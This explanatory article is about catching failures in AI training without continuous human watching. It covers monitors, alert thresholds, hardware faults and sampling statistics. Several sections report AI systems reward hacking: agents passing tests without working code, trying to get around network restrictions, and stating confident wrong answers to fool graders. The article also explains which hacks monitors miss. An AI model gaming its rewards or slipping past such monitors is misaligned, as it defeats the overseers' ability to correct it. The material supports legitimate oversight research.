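# Detecting failures in a developing AI system without continuous human monitoring

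## Why people cannot watch everything a learning system does

Monitoring an AI system in training means examining what it does while it learns, to find faults before they become entrenched or reach users. Large systems produce far more behaviour than people can read, so their developers leave most of this work to monitors, which are programs or models that examine behaviour and flag what looks wrong. When behaviour crosses a monitor's threshold, the monitor sends an alert to a person or another program. People still build the monitors, read what they flag and decide what to do about it, but they don't watch the system continuously.

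Some faults are mechanical, such as a broken processor that corrupts the calculations in a training run. Others are learned, and these are harder to find because a system that has learned to cheat on its tasks can look like one that is getting better at them.

### How a system learns

Much of the training discussed here is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt, or episode. One example is training a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs. The training software gives the agent an unfinished program and a set of tests the finished program should pass. The agent writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought), edits files and runs programs, often repeating these steps before it stops. The software then runs the tests and converts the result into a reward. It also stores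 a transcript of the episode, which records the reasoning, actions and outputs.

An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that choices made in high-scoring episodes become slightly more likely and choices made in low-scoring ones slightly less likely. This changes the policy, the learned rule by which the system chooses its actions. The new policy attempts a new batch of tasks, and the process repeats. The software periodically saves a copy of the system, called a checkpoint.

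The loop responds only to the score. If the agent finds a way to pass the tests without writing a working program, it gets the same reward, and the algorithm makes the trick more likely next time. Scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a training run in which the agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments (an environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores it). The rate of hacking rose sharply after each discovery and fell only after staff noticed and patched the bugs that allowed the hack.

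A toy calculation shows how quickly a hack can spread. Suppose it appears in 0.1% of episodes when the agent first stumbles on it, and each policy update multiplies its odds by 1.1. It will appear in about 0.7% of episodes after 20 updates, 10% after 50, and 93% after 100. Real runs are messier, but a developer who finds the hack at update 20 can repair the environment and lose almost nothing. By update 100, the algorithm has rewarded the hack many times, and repairing the environment does not by itself undo whatever else the agent has learned along the way.

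The cleanest remedy for a failure is to restore the last checkpoint from before it, fix the cause and train again from there. This discards all the training done since that checkpoint, so the loss grows the longer the failure goes unnoticed. If someone finds it only after two months, developers will be tempted to keep the faulty system and try to train the fault out of it rather than discard two months of computing.

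Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes two ways bad training data can affect a model's behaviour in later use. In "direct misalignment", the model repeats what training rewarded. For example, it learns to write the expected test answers straight into its code, and then does the same in real work. In "emergent misalignment", training rewards something narrow and perhaps fairly harmless, and the model generalises from it to different and possibly more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. If emergent misalignment is a real possibility, the harm a hack does inside the training tasks is a poor guide to the harm it will do later.

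Anthropic's staff saw some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview and were somewhat concerned, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. The model then took worrying actions when the company began using it internally. Anthropic thinks direct reinforcement may have played some part, but attributes most of the behaviour to accidental misgeneralisation of a kind it would not expect to see directly in training transcripts. Even someone who read every transcript perfectly might therefore have missed the problem, which is one reason monitoring has to continue after training.

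A fault is easiest to deal with when developers find it before training starts. Anthropic checks its training environments beforehand for reward hacks and for tasks whose instructions do not match their scoring, and it has found and fixed numerous problems this way. It has not measured how well the check works, and it knows that some bad environments got through.

### The cost of reading

Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI had run tens of millions of transcripts through an automatic monitor in the five months to March 2026. These transcripts came only from coding agents used inside the company.

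At five minutes per transcript, reading 10 million transcripts, the low end of that figure, would take about 833,000 hours. That is about 417 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Many people can share the reading, but a company would need 1,000 full-time readers to finish in the five months it took to produce the transcripts. This is expensive but perhaps not unthinkable for a company of OpenAI's size. Reading 30 million transcripts in the same time would require 3,000 readers, and the number grows with every increase in use.

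Five minutes is also too little time for a person to review long, difficult work. OpenAI gives the example of a person reviewing more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, and judges that manual monitoring "almost certainly won't scale". At five minutes per transcript, the reviewer would have to read more than 33 lines a second. Transcripts are also getting longer. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that work on a problem for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company found failures that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it made several changes, including monitoring whole trajectories, meaning tasks from beginning to end. A person would need much more than five minutes to review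 a trajectory this way.

Training transcripts are also too numerous for people to read in full. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview, the company used summarising software to review several hundred thousand of them. Even 300,000 transcripts, at five minutes each, would take one person 25,000 hours to read, or twelve and a half working years, and they would be only a sample from one model's training.

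### An experiment in watching everything

Researchers have tried having humans watch everything a learning system does, on a small scale. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) investigated whether a system could learn by reinforcement without making a single serious mistake. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it has to make a mistake to learn that it is one. That is acceptable when a car learning to drive goes too slowly, but not when it hits a pedestrian.

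The researchers put a person between the agent and its environment. At each step, the person sees the current state of the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The software stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked the action. The researchers use this data to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held out from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

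The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari video games. Two of the researchers watched the agent for 4.5 hours per game (the abstract says four), with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose which outcomes to count as catastrophic.

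| Game | Outcome declared catastrophic | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so preventing them all in two games was a meaningful result. But the researchers made oversight easier by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to be skilled at the game to spot it.

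They also tried penalizing the agent for each catastrophe without blocking it. In Pong, the catastrophes never stopped, even though the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn afterwards. The researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid a mistake, it stops having experiences of it, and later updates gradually overwrite what it learned until it has to make the mistake again to relearn it. To check this explanation, they measured how often an agent that had learned Pong under the scheme still attempted the forbidden move. It did so in about 1.2% of episodes with learning switched on and 0.3% with learning switched off. The rate fell to zero when, with learning off, the agent also always took its most probable action. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and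 0.3.

That result matters beyond Atari. If behaviour can drift this much after a system has mastered its task, a clean inspection of one checkpoint is weak evidence about a checkpoint from the following week, and people have to keep monitoring the system for as long as it is learning.

Oversight failed in a different way in Road Runner. Agents in this game are known to learn to die at a moment that makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they can score more than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and the death rate stayed very low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found a variant in which it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The Blocker had probably not been trained on deaths like this. It failed to block them, and the death rate rose almost to the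 level without oversight.

The researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in their own labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The result supports careful labelling, but it also casts some doubt on human watching as a standard of comparison, because two researchers looking for one kind of event in a few hours of a children's game had mislabelled enough frames to matter. Those 20,000 frames were about one in 800 of the frames the agent had played by the time it found the new trick.

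How would the labour grow with a harder task? Saunders and colleagues offered a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the time a person spends watching, t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so their product, C, was a little under four and a half hours.

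The figure was so low because an agent that is new to Pong constantly attempts the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this well behaved, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, even though the catastrophe was about the simplest anyone could define. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, they imagined forbidding the agent to walk off ledges. They estimated this would take at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At the Pong pace of 0.8 seconds a frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching.

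The better a system behaves, the longer a person has to watch to see it fail. In the conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) called having a person ready to intervene at all times "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms". In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders pointed out that even the safety driver in a self-driving car can find it difficult to notice trouble and act in time. He also said that handing oversight to a classifier breaks down if the agent reaches some situations only late in training. In that case, either a person has to watch the whole time, or something has to detect the new situation and call the person back.

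Robot learning has moved slowly in the second of these directions. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots in the physical world, surveys methods in which a human operator takes over when the robot gets into trouble. These methods generally rely on the operator to watch, choose when to intervene and supply the correction, although one of them, ThriftyDAgger, already bases the decision to intervene on how novel and risky the situation is. The paper proposes a second learning agent to do all three, and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

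Calling a person only when needed saves labour, but catching failures then depends heavily on the monitor that decides when to call. Saunders and colleagues required that, for any new kind of catastrophe, the algorithm either block the action itself or ensure that a person is watching, without ever missing one. No monitor of complex behaviour comes close to that standard, so developers need a way to measure how far short a given monitor falls.

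### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts in five months, and 100 of them contain a real failure. The company runs a monitor over every transcript.

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. If recall is 90%, the monitor flags 90 out of 100 real failures and misses 10.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. At a rate of 0.1%, the monitor is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless transcripts, but across all 9,999,900 of them it still flags about 10,000.

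Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. The monitor has flagged 90 real failures and about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so its precision is about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 flagged transcripts a person reviews will be harmless.

The low precision comes from the rarity of the failures, known as the base rate. If b is the share of transcripts that contain a failure, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

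precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is much smaller than f, false flags far outnumber true ones, however good the recall is. In this example, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from one in a thousand to about nine in a million to reach even 50% precision.

Are 100 failures in 10 million a realistic number? Published rates vary with what the developer counts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one output of the model), which would be up to 1,000 in 10 million. For the training of Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking* gives a rate of about 0.05% of episodes for attempts to get around restrictions on network access, or 5,000 in 10 million. The same monitor would do much better at these rates:

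| Failures in 10 million | Real failures flagged | Real failures missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | about 10,000 | 8.3% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 10,000 | 31% |

The monitor greatly reduces the reading required, even though its precision is below 1% and people who have to work through the flags may well come to see it as a failure. At five minutes each, the 10,090 flagged transcripts take about 840 hours to read, which is five months' work for one person. Reading every transcript would take a thousand people the same five months. A reader finds a failure roughly every nine hours with the monitor, compared with one every 100,000 transcripts, or about four working years, without it.

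Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold usually catches more failures but also produces more false positives. Saunders and colleagues suggested starting their Blocker at a very low threshold, so that it would stop nearly everything suspicious, and then raising it until the agent could learn the game. Each false positive in their scheme blocked a good move. When a monitor checks transcripts afterwards, a false positive only takes up five minutes of someone's time, so the developer can tolerate many more of them, as long as the reviewers can keep up.

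Recall is by far the hardest of these numbers to measure because it requires counting failures that nobody has found, whereas false flags can be counted by reading the flags. Developers therefore plant known examples and see how many the monitor catches. Anthropic did this with the monitor it uses during training and reported that the monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks tested, each often enough that it would have been rated a severe issue had it come up in training. The hacks it missed included doing only the part of a task that would be graded, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. In another case, the monitor mistook an attempted hack for clumsy tool use.

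This 90% is a share of the kinds of hack that Anthropic thought to test, so it does not carry over directly to the failures in real transcripts, some of which will be of kinds that nobody has thought of. Tarre reported that OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how much its monitor missed in real use. The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A monitor that misses one instance of a trick will tend to miss the next, as the Blocker did with the deaths in the corner of the screen, and a trick that earns reward and goes unpunished in training becomes more common.

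Coverage is the share of the system's activity that any monitor sees. The example so far has assumed 100%. If some of the agents ran on machines not connected to the monitor, so that coverage was 80%, and failures were spread evenly, the monitor would see 80 of the 100 failures and flag 72. The company would still correctly describe the monitor as having 90% recall, but 28 failures would go undetected. Failures may also be more common in the unmonitored part, since unusual set-ups are more likely both to lack a monitor and to put the system in situations its developers did not plan for.

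Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery. If an agent begins to misbehave on 1 February, the monitor flags the transcript that night, and a person opens it on 10 February, the delay is nine days, nearly all of it spent in a queue. The monitor's precision affects the delay because false positives add to that queue. The monitor in the example produces about 67 flags a day, which take five and a half hours to read, and one person can just about keep up. If the false-positive rate doubled, that person would fall further behind every day, and the delay would grow with the backlog.

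Detection can take much longer when no monitor is checking for the fault. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a technical error in some of Mythos Preview's training environments, which had given the code that computes the reward access to the model's chain of thought. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes. It had also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

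Developers combine several methods to keep these numbers manageable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and audits designed to provoke failures. Sampling means examining a random share of the episodes, which gives an unbiased estimate of how common a failure is but will often miss a very rare one. Alerting tracks a few measurements of the run instead of the transcripts, and notifies someone when one of them leaves its normal range. With anomaly detection, developers compare the system's behaviour with that of a system they already trust, so they do not have to describe the failure in advance. A language model can also read the transcripts in place of a person, quickly and cheaply enough to cover nearly all of them. Trend tracking compares the same measurement across successive checkpoints or versions, and can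 reveal a change too gradual to see in any single transcript.

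## Automatic alerts on the measurements of large training runs

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, which is too much for anyone to follow in full. But the training software calculates a few numbers at every step, and a simple program can compare each one with a limit.

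### What the software measures

The most important number is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text in the current batch. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in the batch. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. In a healthy run the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, with some jitter because every batch is different.

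The software also calculates the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) moved slightly. Training moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. The gradient's size, called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm jumps, the next update could change the model a lot because of a single batch. Most training software therefore "clips" the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a limit.

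Other measurements concern the hardware, mainly the GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. They include memory errors, how long each step takes and GPU utilisation, or how busy each GPU is. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, gives typical rules, such as alerting when a step takes over 20% longer than before or when GPU utilisation stays below 50% for ten minutes. The notes recommend tying each alert to a particular response, such as replacing a bad machine.

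Fixed limits work for hardware but not for the loss, because a value that is normal on the first day would be alarming a month later. A monitor can instead compare each new value with a moving average of recent ones:

mₜ = 0.99 mₜ₋₁ + 0.01 xₜ

Here xₜ is the measurement at step t and mₜ is the average, which mostly reflects the last hundred or so steps. The monitor keeps a similar running estimate of the standard deviation, the typical size of the jitter, and sends an alert when xₜ is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from mₜ₋₁. Some systems use a cruder rule. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteRobust, which the Chinese company ByteDance uses to keep its training runs going, checks for a fivefold increase in the loss or the gradient norm.

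### What engineers do about an alert

If a machine has failed, engineers or their software replace it and restart the run from the last checkpoint. Usually the whole run has to stop, because the GPUs wait for one another at every step. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that one or two GPUs failed each week while BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was training on 384 GPUs in 2022. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so the run lost an average of an hour and a half of training per crash.

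A loss spike is harder to deal with. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines it as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery over a certain period. Engineers can return to a checkpoint from before the spike and then skip the batches that seemed to cause it, or continue with a lower learning rate, but neither is certain to work. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes a small spike in the training of an open 32-billion-parameter model, after which the loss never fully recovered. The team tried skipping the problematic step and using a different optimizer (the code that turns gradients into updates), and eventually changed the model's design.

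### OPT-175B and the people on call

The training of OPT-175B, Meta's language model with 175 billion parameters, is one of the best-documented cases. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months on 992 GPUs. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced over 100 machines in total, and from the difference between that number and the number of manual restarts, they estimated that there had also been at least 70 automatic restarts.

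The loss also diverged, meaning that it rose and kept rising. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 of these "loss explosions". The engineers got the run going again by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but they had to decide which checkpoint to use, and the loss alone was a poor guide.

Two other measurements helped Zhang and colleagues choose where to restart training. OPT-175B used a 16-bit number format that rounds very small gradients to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor before calculating gradients, then divided the gradients by the same factor. When the numbers became too large for the format, the software reduced the factor. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when training diverged, this factor collapsed towards zero and the size of the values in the model's last layer spiked. They therefore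 picked restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which those values shrank.

The engineers also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scale factor fixed some divergences but not others. It's hard to see how anyone could have written these decisions into an alert rule in advance, since the engineers were still working out what the measurements meant.

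Meta published a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers on call. According to the course notes, which draw on it, the team spent large parts of the day watching the curves, pausing unstable runs and swapping out machines. *OPT-175B*, a set of technical notes on the run, estimates that it lasted 56 to 63 days, of which only 52–59% was useful training. One logbook entry puts the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the other 23 to 30 days cost roughly $1.4 million to $1.8 million.

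Training BLOOM required less attention. Hugging Face automated recovery from most hardware crashes, and usually one person monitored the run. Staff in Europe and western Canada covered most of the day without anyone being on call, although someone still had to check the run on weekends.

### Larger runs with fewer interventions

By 2024 software was handling nearly all interruptions to large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

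Meta has since published figures from a recurring job twice that size. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. That would be about nine a day for the whole job if each server has eight GPUs.

| Run | GPUs | Days of GPU time per interruption | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
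| OPT-175B (2021–22) | 992 | about 570 | 52–59% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 16,000 | about 2,100 | over 90% |
| Meta's later job (2026) | about 32,000 | about 3,500 | 95–97% |

The third column is a rough calculation from the published counts, and the OPT figure includes only restarts due to hardware, but it suggests that each GPU now runs several times longer between interruptions. The larger runs still stop more often because they have many more GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each restart takes 10 minutes, only 44% of the time is left for training. They propose restarting only the group of machines that contains the fault while the others keep training, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80%.

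When a job hangs, thousands of healthy GPUs are waiting for one faulty one, and all of them look stuck. Meta's diagnostic software works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to its end. To test it, the engineers caused about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs. The software identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest.

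The 37 interruptions from numerical faults caused much more trouble. Engineers traced them to seven machines. Finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Meta now also runs the same training on the same data more than once on a single machine, with every source of randomness switched off. If the resulting checkpoints differ, the machine is faulty.

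### Errors that leave the loss looking normal

Numerical faults of this kind often come from silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models, though these figures cover only the events that someone eventually noticed.

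Ordinary hardware protections do not help much. Error-correcting memory repairs data changed in storage, but these faults occur in the circuits that do the calculating, and according to *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) they can depend on the training data. ByteDance therefore reruns the exact workload and data that triggered the failure, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way. Alerts on the loss or gradient can also catch such faults, but only once the damage is large enough to show, a criticism *The Ghost in the Datacenter* makes of ByteRobust's fivefold rule. In three months on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust recorded 38,236 failures that produced an explicit error and 5,948 that did not.

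Software faults can be just as hard to notice. BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so the software split most of its layers across several. It copied some small layers, less than 1% of the model, whole onto every GPU because that was more efficient, and these copies were supposed to stay identical. But a bug in the optimizer caused the software to clip the gradients of these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

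The loss and accuracy showed nothing unusual. The developers found the fault by luck after 10 days, while investigating something else. Otherwise they would have discovered it when someone tried to merge the pieces into one finished model, possibly after three and a half months of training. Jiang and colleagues give different figures for the repair, from 4 days in their slides to 12 in their paper. When they reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies worsened the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

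### Why not set a tighter threshold?

No threshold on the loss would have caught the BLOOM fault early, because the loss looked normal. For faults that do change a measurement slightly, the number of extra false alarms from a tighter threshold is easy to calculate.

Suppose a healthy measurement varies according to the normal distribution, and each step is independent of the last. It will be more than three standard deviations from its average, in one direction or the other, in 0.27% of steps. Over 100,000 steps, that makes about 270 false alarms. Now suppose a fault raises the measurement by three standard deviations. The table shows how several rules would perform, if the average stays where it was before the fault:

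| Alert rule | False alarms in 100,000 healthy steps | Chance of catching a fault that lasts one step | Average wait if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 3 standard deviations | 270 | 50% | 2 steps |
| Beyond 4 | 6 | 16% | 6 steps |
| Beyond 5 | 0.06 | 2% | 44 steps |
| Beyond 3, twice in a row | 0.7 | almost none | 6 steps |

Waiting for two bad steps in a row before raising an alert works well for lasting faults. It nearly eliminates false alarms while delaying the alert by four steps. But it misses a fault that corrupts one step and disappears, so a developer has to know which kind of fault matters more.

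Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the midday heat affected the GPUs, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch a 1% slowdown might have gone off every day at noon. A moving average can also hide a slow fault, because the average moves with the measurement. With the formula given earlier, a measurement that rises by a thousandth of a standard deviation per step never gets more than about a tenth of a standard deviation above its average. After 10,000 steps it has risen by ten standard deviations, but the monitor is hardly more likely to send an alert than before the drift began.

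### When staff stop believing the alarms

Salpekar and colleagues give 20 seconds as the typical time per step for their largest job. At that speed, 100,000 steps take 23 days, and the 270 false alarms arrive at about 12 a day, including nights. A team that applies the same rule to 20 independent measurements will get a false alarm every six minutes.

If the run has five real faults in that time and a single alarm catches them all, over 98% of its alerts are still false, so an engineer who dismisses every alert without looking will almost always be right. People learn from experience that the alarm is usually false, and they respond slowly or stop responding. This is called alert fatigue, and it also affects hospital staff who work with bedside monitors.

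There is little direct evidence of this from training runs, but there is good evidence of the frequent alarms that cause it. Jiang and colleagues tried standard anomaly-detection algorithms on the loss and similar measurements. However they tuned the algorithms, they got numerous alarms throughout training, partly because a healthy loss falls so fast. Relying on people to check the curves instead isn't much better. Jiang and colleagues mention that when Bloomberg trained its language model, the loss stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed.

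Letting software handle routine failures may help engineers keep taking alerts seriously. If engineers had to step in for only three of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, they had much less reason to start ignoring the calls they did get. This works when there is a standard response, such as replacing a machine, and when responding to a false alarm does little harm. Returning to an old checkpoint unnecessarily, however, could throw away hours of good training.

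### Checking rules instead of curves

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which checks for violations of rules that a correct training program should always obey. For BLOOM, the relevant rule is that copies of the same layer must be identical. A check like this doesn't need to allow for jitter, because two copies either match or don't.

Writing thousands of such rules by hand would be impractical, so TrainCheck infers them from programs known to work, such as the official examples that come with training software. It does this in several steps:

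1. It runs the working program and records which functions the program calls, in what order, and how the model's parameters change. It stores a short fingerprint of each block of parameters instead of the parameters themselves.
2. It proposes rules from five templates. One template requires two values to be equal, for example, and another requires certain functions to run in a fixed order.
3. It searches the records for cases where each proposed rule holds and cases where it fails.
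4. It looks for a condition that is true in all the first cases and false in all the second. If it finds one, the rule applies only under that condition. If it can't, it discards the rule.

The last step matters because most useful rules hold only in some circumstances. For example, the rule "parameters on different GPUs are equal" is false for most of a split model. It failed 38 times for every time it held in the records TrainCheck used, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found from a run on two GPUs that the rule always held for layers the software had copied instead of splitting.

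During the real run, TrainCheck records only what its chosen rules need and reports any violation. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, the faulty clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third. It would have reported the fault even if the copies had differed by only one part in a hundred million.

The researchers reproduced 20 real errors of various kinds, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the cause. Detectors that looked for spikes, stalled trends and anomalies in the loss and similar measurements together found two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. These detectors used the same settings for every error, so an engineer might do a little better by tuning them for a particular run. TrainCheck missed a miscalculation that ended training too early and a bug that left some parameters out of the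 saved checkpoint. It also helped find six previously undiagnosed bugs, three of which developers have confirmed and fixed.

The researchers measured false alarms on 63 training programs with no known bugs. The false-positive rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had inferred its rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. In one of the six new cases, however, only 52 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were real signs of the bug. The researchers quickly dismissed the other 48, many of which came from rules that did not suit that type of model.

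With 100 rules in use, the checks usually slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy program took 1.6 times as long. Six example programs can yield about 3,000 rules, and checking them all would be impractical, so someone has to choose which ones to use.

These are good results, but the experiments used at most eight GPUs, and the system targets only outright errors in software and hardware. It can't determine whether a learning rate is too high, and it covers only Python code, while much of the heaviest calculation happens in other languages. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, March 2026) still described normal practice as relying on coarse, noisy signals sampled from time to time.

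*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system meant to catch silent errors before a long training run begins. The system compares each part of the training process with an independent reference. To check that saving a model does not alter it, for example, the system trains for one step with the learning rate set to zero and confirms that the exported parameters are the same as the originals. Where numerical noise is unavoidable, it measures the noise first and fails a group of layers only if the gradient differs from the reference by more than four times that amount. A coding agent runs the checks, and a person approves its plans and confirms each problem. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across five models and three training frameworks.

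### Healthy measurements and bad lessons

Wen and colleagues point out that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives. If a fault in data preparation produces the wrong tokens, the model can learn them and the loss will still fall.

Automatic alerts can also miss a failure when the equipment and software work but the task itself is at fault. For example, a coding agent may discover how to pass its tests without writing a working program. No GPU fails, the gradients can stay at their normal size, and all the copies of every layer still match. The average reward goes up, which is what engineers hope to see. An alert on a sudden rise in reward might prompt someone to investigate, but a real improvement in the agent's coding would set it off too. To tell the two apart, a person or another program has to examine what the agent did in individual episodes.

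## Random testing and targeted search for rare failures

If episodes are sampled at random, a short calculation gives the number someone has to examine to find a rare failure, and that number is usually discouragingly large. Much of the research on rare failures therefore focuses on finding better ways to choose episodes than random sampling.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent of one another. A randomly chosen episode is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, so n episodes are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

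1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So it takes about 3/p episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same calculation works in reverse. If n episodes contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes, the numbers are:

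| Episodes examined | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Upper limit on the rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 460,000 | 99% | 1 in 153,000 |

A 5% random sample of 10 million episodes, like the one in OpenAI's monitoring system of October 2026, would contain 500,000 episodes and almost certainly include at least one failure this rare. For a failure ten times rarer, the chance would drop to about 40%.

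Small tests with no failures can look more reassuring than they are. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small language model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after training. By the rule of three, that puts both failure rates below 1 in 667, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

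Measuring a failure rate precisely takes more episodes than finding one failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 episodes contains three failures on average, but one or six would not be surprising. A tester needs about 100 failures, or about 10 million episodes, to get the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. Detecting a change in the rate between two checkpoints can take even more.

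These figures also assume that the examiner recognises every failure. If a monitor with 90% recall examines the episodes, the number required rises from 300,000 to 333,000.

### Episodes that share a faulty task

Episodes in reinforcement learning are often not independent, because the agent attempts the same task many times. If the task has a loophole, the agent may exploit it repeatedly.

Suppose an agent attempts each of 10,000 tasks 100 times. One task has a faulty test, and the agent cheats in ten of its attempts at that task, so there are ten failures in a million episodes, or 1 in 100,000. A tester who picks 3,000 tasks at random and reads every attempt at them will read 300,000 episodes but has only a 30% chance of picking the faulty task. A tester who instead picks 300,000 episodes at random from all the tasks has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. Because the first tester's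 episodes come from only 3,000 tasks, finding no failures shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks have such a fault.

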